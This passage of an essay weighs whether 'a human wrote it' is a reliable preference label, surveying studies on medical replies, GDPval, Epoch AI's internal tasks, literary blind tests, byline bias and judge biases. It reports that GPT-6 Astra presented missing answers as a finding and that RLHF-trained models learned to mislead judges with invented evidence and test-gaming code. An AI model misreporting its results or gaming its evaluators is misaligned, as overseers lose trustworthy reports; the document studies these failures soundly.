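Ovsyannikova's participants were onlookers, and the person with the problem might judge the replies differently, particularly after learning that a machine wrote one of them. In the forum study, readers rated replies as more empathetic when they believed a doctor had written them, regardless of who actually had. Chatbot replies that the researchers had presented as a doctor's received the highest ratings.

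People have also felt understood by much simpler programs. *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI and couple therapy, opens with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, remarked on "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding" with very little machinery. No trainer would use ELIZA's replies as a model of good counselling. These experiments therefore support a low q for sounding compassionate to a reader, but they don't settle q for helping someone over weeks of conversation.

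### A day's work from an experienced professional

A typical reply in these studies takes minutes to write, but OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people on work that takes most of a day. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and film editors. These are the mostly digital occupations that account for the most pay in each of nine large sectors of the US economy. The researchers hired people from those occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, to turn their own past work into tasks.

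Each of the 1,320 tasks has a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work by the professional. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to produce an illustrated guide to booking the club's guest accommodation, using notes and screenshots from colleagues. At least three people reviewed each task, and the professionals revised the tasks in response.

For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the human's work with the models'. They saw the request and reference files, ranked the unlabelled deliverables and explained their choices. The original work had taken nearly seven hours on average, and judging a comparison took more than an hour. The researchers collected three attempts per model on each task and had three experts judge each attempt.

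The experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's in 12.5% of comparisons, and GPT-5's in 39.0%. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied in 47.6%. An updated summary of *GDPval* for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, gives a figure of roughly 74% for the top model.

The percentages for the top models count a tie as a full success for the model, so subtracting them from 100% gives too low a value of q. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these results, therefore shows wins separately from wins plus ties. If none of Claude's 47.6% were ties, q would be 0.52, and if all of them were, it would be 0.76. For the later model, the limits are 0.26 and 0.63. If a tenth of all comparisons were ties, q would have fallen from 0.57 to 0.31 between the two sets of results, and a trainer who kept using a value of q measured in 2025 would soon have had most of the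 labels backwards.

### What the GDPval average conceals

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded partly because of how its work looked. Patwardhan and colleagues found that it was especially good at formatting documents and laying out slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude did best on every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led but win rates were low. Chat models answer mostly in text, so a trainer who took q from the overall result could underestimate how often a professional's written answer was better. The format itself may not cause the difference, however, because the tasks with plain-text answers belong to different occupations from those that require slides or spreadsheets.

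The models' win rates were also highest on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and fell steadily as the tasks got longer. In some sectors every model had a low win rate, while the strongest models were close to parity in government, retail and wholesale trade. A single q for "professional work" would therefore be too high for some of these tasks and too low for others.

Experts could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not edit the content. Editing it would have improved the blinding, but the experts would then have judged something the models had not written.

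A "rejected" label can leave out a lot about a response's quality. The researchers asked other experts in the same field to rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human's. The experts most often judged the model's work acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% "catastrophic", and in 23% the new expert thought the model's work was better.

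In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a professional's work on one task costs $361 in wages and that an expert's review costs $86. A trainer who already has the human deliverable could save the $86 by relying on the authorship label and assuming that the human work is better. Skipping the review would be reasonable if q were 0.95, but not if it were near 0.5, especially when the trainer has already spent four times as much on the human work.

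### Work inside one organisation

GDPval's requests spell out almost everything the worker needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Employees seldom get instructions as detailed as the originals, and usually fill the gaps from their knowledge of the organisation.

Epoch AI tested models under those conditions on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as planning research and designing graphics, and marked the results against the standards Epoch applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The top-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

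Hong and colleagues count 65% of the pieces of work as failures, because a manager would have rejected or revised each of them. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style to follow, but it produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, while a staff designer had made a simple one.

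*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models in November. Still, none met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

Models beat experienced professionals in most of GDPval's comparisons but could not do any of Epoch's tasks to its standard, partly because the two evaluations measure different things. A model wins a GDPval comparison if its work is better than one person's, which may itself have faults, but it passes Epoch's test only if its work has no serious faults. Some of GDPval's human deliverables might fail such a test too. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks as models master them will tend to leave a set that models fail.

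The remaining difference probably comes from context and judgment. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work where they had to pick up a pattern from examples or decide what mattered. Epoch's designers know what Epoch wants a chart to look like, much as people know how their own emails should sound. If Epoch's employees usually meet their standard, q for these tasks should be close to 1, even against the best models of late 2026.

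### The value of q in each comparison

The table's figures for Brooks and colleagues come from direct comparisons, and the limit for Guo and colleagues comes from their statistical test. The GDPval ranges cover every possible share of ties. Where researchers give only average ratings or a general preference, the table shows the likely direction, because one side can have the higher average rating and still lose most of the paired comparisons. The table leaves out HealthBench, which scores each answer against a checklist.

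| Study and task | Human writers | Model | Judges | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks and colleagues: health questions | Doctors on Reddit | GPT-4 | 52 physicians | 0.21 |
| Brooks and colleagues: health questions | Doctors on Reddit | Meta AI | 52 physicians | 0.26 |
| Guo and colleagues: diabetes advice | Six senior specialists | GPT-5.1 with guidelines | The same specialists | At most about 0.2, exact ties aside |
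| *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*: care after hospital | Physicians | Healink and other AI systems | 16 physicians | Probably below 0.5 |
| OpenAI: health conversations | Doctors with unlimited time | GPT-5.5 Instant | A panel of doctors, perhaps not blinded | Probably below 0.5 |
| *Human vs. artificial intelligence*: drug treatment | Physicians | ChatGPT | Beginner to expert evaluators | Probably above 0.5 |
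| Ovsyannikova and colleagues: compassionate replies | Non-experts and crisis responders | An AI model | 556 onlookers | Probably below 0.5 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues: professional tasks, 2025 | Professionals in 44 occupations | Claude Opus 4.1 | Experts in the same occupation | 0.52 to 0.76 |
| *GDPval* update: professional tasks, 2026 | Professionals in 44 occupations | Top model | Experts in the same occupation | About 0.26 to 0.63 |
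| Hong: Epoch AI's own work | Epoch employees | Six models of late 2026 | Graders using Epoch's staff standard, not blinded pairs | Close to 1 if employees meet the standard |

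## Blind comparisons of literary writing, with and without the author's identity

Readers comparing two passages of fiction can do little more than decide which they think is better written, whereas a doctor comparing two answers about a medicine can check the dose, and a GDPval expert can check a piece of work against the request. Many readers also care who the author is. Any estimate of q from literary comparisons therefore depends on which readers took part and what they knew or guessed about the author.

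### Creative writers against three models

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers through leading American creative-writing programmes for *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025, revised March 2026). All but one had completed or were taking a Master of Fine Arts, the usual professional degree in the field.

The writers imitated 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. For every author, three writers each wrote a passage of up to 450 words. They worked from twenty extracts from the author's books, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of a real passage whose content they had to follow. They earned $75 per passage and could take as long as they liked, so haste is a less likely explanation for weak work here than it was with the diabetes specialists. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all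 2024 models, were given the same instructions.

Chakrabarty and colleagues paired each of the 150 human passages with a model's passage on the same content. Readers saw the two in random order, without names, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they saw the author's original and chose the imitation closer to its style. Three of the 28 writers and 19 general readers with college degrees judged each pair. No writer judged a pair that included their own work. The whole project had 516 general readers.

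### Reading the odds ratios

The results are odds ratios. If something has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), so an event that happens three times in four has odds of 3. Each ratio here is the odds that a reader picks the model's passage divided by the odds that a reader picks the human one. A ratio above 1 means readers were more likely to pick the model's passage, and below 1 means the opposite.

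Readers had to choose exactly one passage from each pair, so the odds for the human passage are the inverse of the odds for the model's. The ratio is therefore a square:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2, \qquad p = \frac{\sqrt{\text{OR}}}{1+\sqrt{\text{OR}}}$$

Here p is the probability that a reader picks the model's passage. If readers pick it 75% of the time, the odds ratio is 9, which sounds far more lopsided.

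For writing quality, the odds ratio among the trained readers was 0.13. Its square root, 0.36, is the models' odds of winning a comparison, which gives them a win rate of 27% and a q of 0.73. Mistaking 0.13 for plain odds would give a win rate of about 12%. The formula also reproduces the probabilities that Chakrabarty and colleagues report for their later results, such as 0.58 for an odds ratio of 1.87.

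So the trained readers clearly preferred the human passages, but an authorship label based on their taste would still be wrong more than a quarter of the time. Among the general readers, who judged the same passages, the odds ratio was 1.82, which puts the models' win rate at 57% and q at 0.43.

### After training on an author's complete works

The human writers had chosen which authors to imitate and presumably knew their books. To give models a similar advantage, Chakrabarty and colleagues next bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut them into extracts of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o describe what happens in each extract, then fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o for each author to produce the extracts from their descriptions. This is SFT with a celebrated author as the demonstrator. The researchers kept the passages used in the test out of the training data and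 checked that the models weren't copying from the books.

Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with each of the three human imitations of the same author, making 90 pairs. Three trained readers and 21 general readers judged each pair. The values of q in the table follow from the odds ratios.

| Model | Readers | Odds ratio, quality | q, quality | Odds ratio, style | q, style |
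|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | Trained writers | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Prompted only | General readers | 1.82 | 0.43 | 1.06 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on the author | Trained writers | 1.87 | 0.42 | 8.16 | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned on the author | General readers | 5.42 | 0.30 | 16.65 | 0.20 |

After fine-tuning, even the trained readers preferred the model's passages. The change was largest for style, as expected, since the model had trained on everything the author had published. The trained readers' preference on quality was modest, with a 95% confidence interval for q of about 0.37 to 0.48.

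The two halves of the table cover different sets of authors and models, which could account for part of the change. But for 24 of the 30 authors, readers chose the fine-tuned model's passages over the human ones more often than they had chosen the prompted models' passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors. That figure combines both groups of readers, and because there were seven general readers for every trained one, it mostly reflects the general readers' preferences.

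Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, and imitations of authors with more published work were no better. So a fairly small amount of excellent human writing was enough to make trained readers prefer a model they had disliked.

This experiment used both the authors' own books and other writers' imitations of them. The books were very good demonstrations, and a model improved greatly by imitating them. The writers' imitations then lost to that model more often than not. A trainer who marked every human passage as better would give the imitations a label that only the books deserved. The writers might have done better against the models in their own voices.

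### One experiment in two papers

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same judgments as the paper discussed above, so its figures are not independent confirmation. Experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases when models had only a prompt, and the AI passage in 62.2% after fine-tuning. Both papers describe 28 writers, 50 authors, and sets of 150 and 90 pairs, and they give the same statistics for agreement among the experts and the same ethics approval number.

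The percentages differ because Chakrabarty and Dhillon count each pair once, by the majority vote of its three expert judges, and a majority vote magnifies a preference. If each judge independently favours the human passage 73.5% of the time, at least two of the three will favour it about 83% of the time. Judges of the same pair are not fully independent, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how the same votes can yield both figures.

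Whether 0.83 or 0.73 is the better estimate of q depends on why experts disagree. If they share a standard and sometimes misapply it, 0.83 is better, because a majority vote removes some of the mistakes. If they have different tastes, 0.73 is better, because it is the chance that another expert will prefer the human passage.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon report a smaller group of 131 general readers, five of whom judged each pair. The majority chose the AI passage in 56% of pairs before fine-tuning and 68.9% after, which is close to the result with 516 readers. When explaining their choices, the general readers often praised flow and clarity, while the experts said more about narrative voice and imagery.

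Neither paper compares the fine-tuned models' writing with the real authors' own work. Chakrabarty and Dhillon explain that readers might recognise an original passage or find it online. The comparison would help a trainer, because a model fine-tuned on Atwood could beat a student's imitation of her and still write worse than Atwood.

### How far the judges agreed

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. For the quality of the prompted passages, it was 0.41 among trained readers and only 0.08 among general readers. At 0.08, two general readers given the same pair choose the same passage about 55% of the time. General readers preferred the models only slightly overall, and a preference label from one of them would be a poor predictor of what the next would choose.

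After fine-tuning, kappa for quality rose to 0.67 among the trained readers, so two of them would choose the same passage about 84% of the time. They agreed more even though their overall preference had moved closer to an even split, so the model's passage must have been clearly better in some pairs and clearly worse in others. An authorship label can't be used to tell these pairs apart. Always choosing the human passage would have matched a trained reader's choice about 42% of the time, half as often as another trained reader's choice would have.

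However, the trained readers may not have been fully blind. An AI-detection program flagged 97% of the prompted passages, and the more likely it rated a passage to be AI-written, the less the trained readers liked it. It flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned passages, and for those the link with preference largely disappeared. Clichés and two other measured features of style accounted for only about a quarter of the original link. The rest may come from weaknesses the researchers didn't measure, but some readers may also have recognised a chatbot's style and marked the passage down for that reason. If so, 0.73 overestimates how often the human passage was better written.

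The trained readers also came from the same kind of programme as the human writers they were judging. If such programmes teach a particular taste, that taste would have favoured the human writers. A panel of editors or critics would have been a useful check.

### Larger audiences and short texts

General readers gave a similar verdict in a blind quiz by Roose and Thompson, published in *The New York Times* in March 2026, which compared passages by people and by AI. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI text, so q was about 0.46. With that many readers, chance can't explain the lead. But a quiz has room for only a few passages, and a different selection might have reversed the result. The readers were also people who chose to take a quiz about AI writing.

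Accomplished authors don't necessarily do better with such an audience. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence tested eight very short stories, some by AI and others by published fantasy writers, including Robin Hobb. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the 964 voters gave their highest rating to an AI story and rated the AI stories higher on average. These authors were not imitating anyone, though they may have put less effort into a few hundred words for a blind test than into a novel.

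In a 2024 study, Porter and Machery found that non-expert readers rated AI poems above those of well-known poets for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Readers were also more likely to think the AI poems were written by humans than to think so of the human poems. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler and easier to understand, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence produced by AI.

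All of these texts are short, and some of what makes fiction good or bad appears only over a whole story. 404 Media's *AI fiction is easy to detect because it's stupid and bad* describes an analysis of more than 50,000 AI-generated stories, which tended to over-explain their themes and follow tidy, single-threaded plots. Protagonists in human stories made more morally ambiguous choices, and the stories handled time in more complex ways. GPT models relied too much on dream sequences, and Claude's plots built up very little. A reader would probably not notice any of these differences in a single 450-word extract.

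Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that an extract isolates the voice and style that a writer has to sustain throughout a longer work. That is a fair defence of what they measured, but they also acknowledge that the models they tested couldn't keep a long narrative coherent without human help. A plot with a single thread isn't necessarily a fault, since some readers like a story that is easy to follow. But a trainer who wants a model to write whole stories should not use a q of 0.42 taken from passages of this length. Much stronger models have appeared since 2024, so the figures for prompted models could also understate how well current models write.

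### Separating the text from the byline

Outside experiments, readers usually know who wrote a story, or think they do. Suppose a researcher showed people two stories, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, each correctly labeled. If readers preferred the person's story, the reason could be the writing or the label.

Sears and Weisberg (2026) separated these two effects by giving some participants a false byline. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* reports that 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers told each participant that a person or an AI had written the story, then asked them to rate its quality and how engaging and absorbing they found it.

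There were thus four combinations of text and byline. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), the ChatGPT stories scored 6% higher for quality, and a human byline added about another 3%. If a human story with an AI byline scores 100, and the two effects simply add up, the four averages would be roughly these:

| | AI byline | Human byline |
|---|---|---|
| Human story | 100 | 103 |
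| ChatGPT story | 106 | 109 |

The effect of the text is the difference between the rows, averaged over the two bylines. The effect of the byline is the difference between the columns, averaged over the two kinds of story:

$$\text{text} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(106-100)+(109-103)\big] = 6, \qquad \text{byline} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(103-100)+(109-106)\big] = 3$$

With only truthful bylines, the researchers would have found ChatGPT ahead by 3 points, 106 to 103. They could not have known that its text had a 6-point advantage, which the byline reduced by 3.

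Based on these figures, readers who knew which stories ChatGPT wrote would still have rated them higher. Chakrabarty and colleagues leave open the question of whether disclosure would cancel the appeal of AI writing, which their study can't answer because none of its readers knew who wrote the texts. Sears and Weisberg's result suggests that disclosure reduces that appeal without removing it, at least for free short stories.

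The result comes from only six stories, so the 6% may not hold for human and AI fiction in general. It also doesn't give a value for q, because each participant read only one story. Some participants may have doubted the byline, which would make its effect look smaller than it is. The effect also varied between people, with those who had a more positive view of AI giving higher ratings to stories with an AI byline than sceptics did.

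### A persistent penalty

The effect of the byline is well established. Chu and Liu varied text and byline separately in a 2024 study. Live Science's *We are instinctively turned off by stories labeled AI-generated* quotes Chu as saying that people dislike a story when they think AI wrote it, whether or not it did.

A much larger project, published in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, included sixteen experiments with 27,491 people. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes the first five, in which participants rated poems and stories by ChatGPT for quality, creativity and enjoyment. Some participants believed a person had written them. The researchers varied the form (poetry or prose), the narrator (first or third person) and the emotional tone. They also replaced human characters with animals, aliens and robots,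 in case readers objected only to a machine writing about human life. Work with an AI byline received lower ratings throughout, and none of these changes consistently reduced the gap.

University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, which appears to describe the same experiments, adds that the penalty also applied when AI had written only part of the text. It persisted even when the researchers tried to reduce people's aversion.

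The effect of a byline can persist without being large. In Sears and Weisberg's study, it was half the size of the difference between the stories. These experiments also can't show which author writes better. When readers rate the same poem differently under two bylines, they are reacting to something other than its words, and comparing bylines can detect only that reaction.

Bylines also affect language models' judgments. Haverals and Martin's *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) used passages inspired by *Exercises in Style*, a book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one small incident in many styles. According to Princeton CDH's *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (2025), 556 people and a panel of language models compared an original passage with an AI's attempt at the same style and chose which captured the style better. The researchers sometimes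 swapped the bylines. Both the people and the models tended to favour whichever text had the human byline.

Their question was about how well a passage fits a style, which is narrower than overall quality, but the result still matters to anyone who uses a model as a judge. Replacing an authorship label with a judge's label achieves little if the judge can see who wrote each answer, because the judge's bias makes its label depend partly on authorship. A developer can easily avoid this by leaving the author out of the judge's instructions. The same precaution makes sense for reference answers, since describing one as "written by a human expert" could affect how the judge uses it.

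### Lower ratings, but the same willingness to pay

People may say they value a story less without acting on that judgment. In *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested this with a single story written by GPT-4 in the style of the fiction author Jason Brown. They paid a nationally representative sample of more than 650 people $3.50 each to read and assess it. Half knew that AI had written the story, while the others believed it was Brown's.

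After reading the first half, participants rated how predictable, evocative and emotionally engaging it was. Those who knew about the AI gave lower ratings, but they were willing to spend as much money and time on the story as the others.

Ratings may partly reflect opinions about AI, which people can express without giving anything up. Someone who is halfway through a story and wants to know how it ends has a reason to keep reading, whoever wrote it. Alternatively, small sums of money may be too imprecise a measure to detect a real but slight difference. Because participants had already started the story, the experiment can't show how many would have picked it up in a bookshop with ChatGPT's name on the cover.

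The result supports Chakrabarty and colleagues' suspicion that disclosure may not protect authors' sales. They note that readers might also accept a book by AI because it is cheaper. A trainer could therefore get different preference labels for the same pair depending on whether the labels come from the ratings of readers who know who wrote each text or from what those readers do afterward.

### When the author is part of the work's value

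These experiments establish only that readers care about the author. Whether they are wrong to care depends on what they want from the text. Il Foglio concludes from the experiments that caring is a mistake, and calls the idea that a story is worth more because of the life and effort behind it an aesthetic prejudice.

People often value things partly for where they came from. A perfect copy of a painting is worth less than the original, and a wedding ring is worth more to its owner than an identical one from the same shop. The same can be true of writing. Annie Ernaux, one of the 50 authors in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, is known for books about her own life. Trained readers might prefer a model's page to a human writer's imitation of her, or even to a page by Ernaux herself, but they would not learn from it anything that had happened to her.

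The belief that a person wrote a text can change how people read it as well as how they score it. Haverals and Martin cite research in which readers saw the same metaphors attributed to either a famous twentieth-century poet or a computer program. When the metaphors were attributed to the poet, readers found them more meaningful, understood them faster and came up with richer interpretations. A reader who expects an intention behind a text looks for one, and may get more out of the text as a result.

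Writers have their own reasons to care about human authorship. Weisberg argues that writing serves purposes beyond the finished product, such as self-expression and reflection. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of their 28 writers a few weeks after the experiment and told them that they had sometimes preferred AI passages. Many responded by valuing writing more for its process and intention, and less for the quality of the prose. One contrasted the polish of AI's first attempt with the slow revision human writing needs. The writers had an obvious motive to change the criterion after losing by the old one, but that doesn't make the new one wrong. People were already keeping diaries that nobody else would read long before chatbots existed.

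One way to tell prejudice from a reasonable preference is to ask how readers would react if they learned that the byline was false. Someone who gave a poem a low mark for rhythm because of an AI byline would have to admit that the rhythm was the same all along and that they had misjudged the text. Someone who read an account of a father's death to learn how another person had lived through it would feel deceived if there had been no such person, because they had judged the text correctly but were wrong about a fact that mattered.

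By this test, authorship is part of the value of memoir, testimony, personal letters, condolences and apologies. The same is true of product reviews, since a review of a blouse is of little use to shoppers if the reviewer hasn't worn it. Fiction is a mixed case, because some readers want a good story and don't mind where it came from, while others read a novel as one person's view of the world. For a bug fix, a summary of a report or an explanation of why bread goes stale, the author matters mainly as evidence of whether the text is right.

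Even where authorship has value in itself, it makes a poor training label, because training can change only the text a model writes. Suppose a person's essay about losing a parent is worth 7 points as prose and a model's is worth 8, and that readers reasonably give another 3 points to an essay by someone who actually suffered the loss. The person's essay is then better, by 10 points to 8, and a trainer is right to mark it as chosen. But a model that learns to write exactly like that essay produces prose worth 7 points, one less than before, and can't earn the other 3 because it hasn't lost a parent.

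A model could appear to earn those points if readers thought a person had written its work. In the table based on Sears and Weisberg's results, a ChatGPT story with a human byline has the highest score. A developer who collects ratings from people who have to guess the author would therefore reward a model for passing as human as well as for writing better. Telling the raters that AI wrote both texts would remove the reward for passing as human, if they believed it.

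## Whether a blind preference measures quality

Hiding the author stops judges from favouring a name, but they can still choose the worse text. They may prefer an answer because it is longer, has neat headings, or agrees with what they already believe. Developers train models on people's choices, so models get a great deal of practice at pleasing readers in these ways, while a baker who writes two sentences about bread has had no such practice. A model may therefore win a blinded comparison even when the baker's answer is better.

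Supporters of the authorship label can add that it avoids this kind of reward hacking, because nothing the model writes will change the label. So even if judges prefer the model's answers 60% of the time, a trainer might still do better to mark every human answer as chosen.

### Random mistakes and one-sided mistakes

Whether that advice is right depends on the kind of mistakes the judges make. Let a_H be the probability that judges pick the human answer when it is better, and a_M the probability that they pick the model's answer when that one is better. The human answer then wins a share w of the comparisons, where

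$$w = q\,a_H + (1-q)(1-a_M), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{w-(1-a_M)}{a_H+a_M-1}$$

Suppose the model wins 60% of comparisons, so w, the share the human answer wins, is 0.4. If judges are right 73% of the time whichever answer is better, then q, the share of comparisons in which the human answer is actually better, is 0.28. Random mistakes pull any result towards an even split, so the model's real lead is larger than the measured one.

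But if judges are right 90% of the time when the model's answer is better and only 60% of the time when the human one is, then the human answers are better 60% of the time (q = 0.6), even though the model won. Subtracting the model's win rate from 100%, as in the earlier estimates of q, assumes that the two kinds of mistake cancel out.

### Wrong answers that readers preferred

An early study of programmers found one-sided mistakes. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. They found errors in 52% of the answers and unnecessary material in 77%. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time.

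They then showed 12 programmers, most of them students, some of ChatGPT's answers alongside the accepted human ones, without labels. The programmers could run the code and search the web, but couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They preferred the human answer in 65% of comparisons. But they failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers as incorrect, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred contained errors. Seven of the 12 said logical, readable explanations had convinced them.

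These figures imply that the programmers chose a faulty ChatGPT answer in about 27% of all comparisons. If the human answer was better in each of those comparisons, and the programmers' other choices were right, q was about 0.92, well above the 0.65 estimated from their preferences. But 0.92 is probably too high, because Kabir and colleagues counted an answer as incorrect if any statement in it was wrong, and some of those answers would still have solved the problem. The study also covered only eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had got wrong.

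Training models on human approval can make judges err more often. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated how people judge such work. The reward for programs depended on passing only the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests of their own. People approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but it was hardly any more correct.

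| Task | Source of the reward | Judges' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on a passage | General preferences between chatbots | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions on a passage | Judgments of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | The two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Judges of the passage questions chose between two answers, so their 58.5% error rate was worse than chance. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for.

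These judges had only three minutes for a question and ten for a program, and the models had 7 billion parameters. The strongest models of 2026 would get far more of these questions right, so judges would have fewer errors to miss, but the remaining errors may be harder to spot. A judge's accuracy can probably still fall during training, so a trainer who measures a_H once, before training begins, can't assume that it will stay the same.

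Experts can misjudge quality too. In a blinded comparison, experts rated research ideas from an AI agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, above those of human researchers. To follow up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each to carry out, which took about 100 hours. New reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

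| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas had lower final scores than the human ideas, but with so few projects, that difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores also fell more from the first round, and that difference is statistically significant, so the first-round judges had overrated them relative to the human ideas. A trainer who labelled the ideas after the first round would have favoured the AI ideas, and the later results don't support that choice.

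### Length, layout and ease of reading

Longer texts have more chances to include what a reader hoped to find, and readers can take their detail as a sign of care. Length also affects comparisons between human writers. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of Reddit stories for *LitBench*, a test of how well models judge fiction, and the story with more votes was longer in 65% of pairs. A scoring model trained on data not filtered for length learned to strongly prefer the longer story.

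Researchers can control for length by setting a word limit. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, did this when they asked models for abstracts of scientific papers, because the abstracts otherwise came out two to three times as long as the human ones. Researchers can also correct for length afterwards. Suppose the model's answer is longer in 80% of pairs, and wins 70% of those and 45% of the rest. Its overall win rate is 65%, but it would be 57.5% if each side were longer equally often. A study should report both rates, because the lower one is the better guide to quality if the extra length is padding, and the higher one is better if users want the extra detail.

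Fein and colleagues used a different correction, discarding pairs until the winning story was the shorter one as often as the longer one. This works well for their benchmark but would be a poor way to estimate q. If the model's answer were always the longer one, discarding pairs until the longer answer won half of them would estimate q as 0.5 regardless of the judges' preferences.

Layout is harder to equalise. Headings and bullet points help readers find things, but they can also make a thin answer look well organised. Kabir and colleagues presented both answers with the same fonts and code formatting, yet the programmers still identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, mainly from its wording, structure and length. A stricter study could convert both answers to plain paragraphs, but that would be unfair for work such as slides, where layout is part of the job, and GDPval's best model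 in 2025 had its strongest results on file types other than plain text.

A blind preference can mislead when judges mistake a smooth explanation for a correct one. To reduce this problem, researchers can have a model rewrite both answers in the same style, provided someone checks that the rewriting hasn't added or removed errors. They can also plant an error in a good answer and ask judges to choose between the two versions. The share who prefer the original shows how well judges detect that kind of error when the style is the same.

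### How people and models weigh citations

Citations can make an answer look reliable whether or not the sources support it. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) compared how human experts and four model judges reacted to citations. Both groups saw the same pairs of model-written answers to scientific questions. A regression estimated the effect of each feature, including length and how much of the content appeared in only one answer, while holding the others constant.

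The table shows results for the smaller of the two collections, which has 169 pairs. Each figure is how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead on that feature grows by one standard deviation.

| Feature of the answer | Human experts | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +11.7 | +7.8 and +8.8 for two judges, unclear for two |
| More citations | −6.5 | No clear effect |
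| Citations that don't match the reference list | −10.1 | No clear effect |
| Greater length | +21.4 | +5.9 to +11.2 for three judges, none for one |

The experts sensibly marked answers down for mismatched citations, while the models did not clearly do so. But the experts also had the strongest preference for long answers. The human judges in the larger collection of 12,249 pairs showed no clear preference for length. A correction for length from one study may therefore be wrong for another, even when both use experts.

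The experts could open the cited sources, but the models saw only the text. Hou and colleagues tested the models further by damaging the reference lists. Scrambling the words in titles or changing publication years made the models 6 to 20 points less likely to prefer an answer. Attaching each title to the wrong link made them only 2 to 4 points less likely to prefer it, although a reader who clicked the links would find the wrong papers. The regression results are correlations, so the experts may have been reacting to other faults in answers with mismatched citations.

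### The taste of model judges

Developers now get most of their preference labels from models, so it matters whether models favour text written by models. Laurito and colleagues asked language models to recommend one of two products, papers or films. Both options were the same item, described once by a person and once by a model. Nobody told the judges who had written each description. The table gives the results for text by GPT-4 and the value of q that each group's choices would imply.

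| Item | Models choosing GPT-4's text | People choosing GPT-4's text | q according to models | q according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% | 0.22 | 0.39 |
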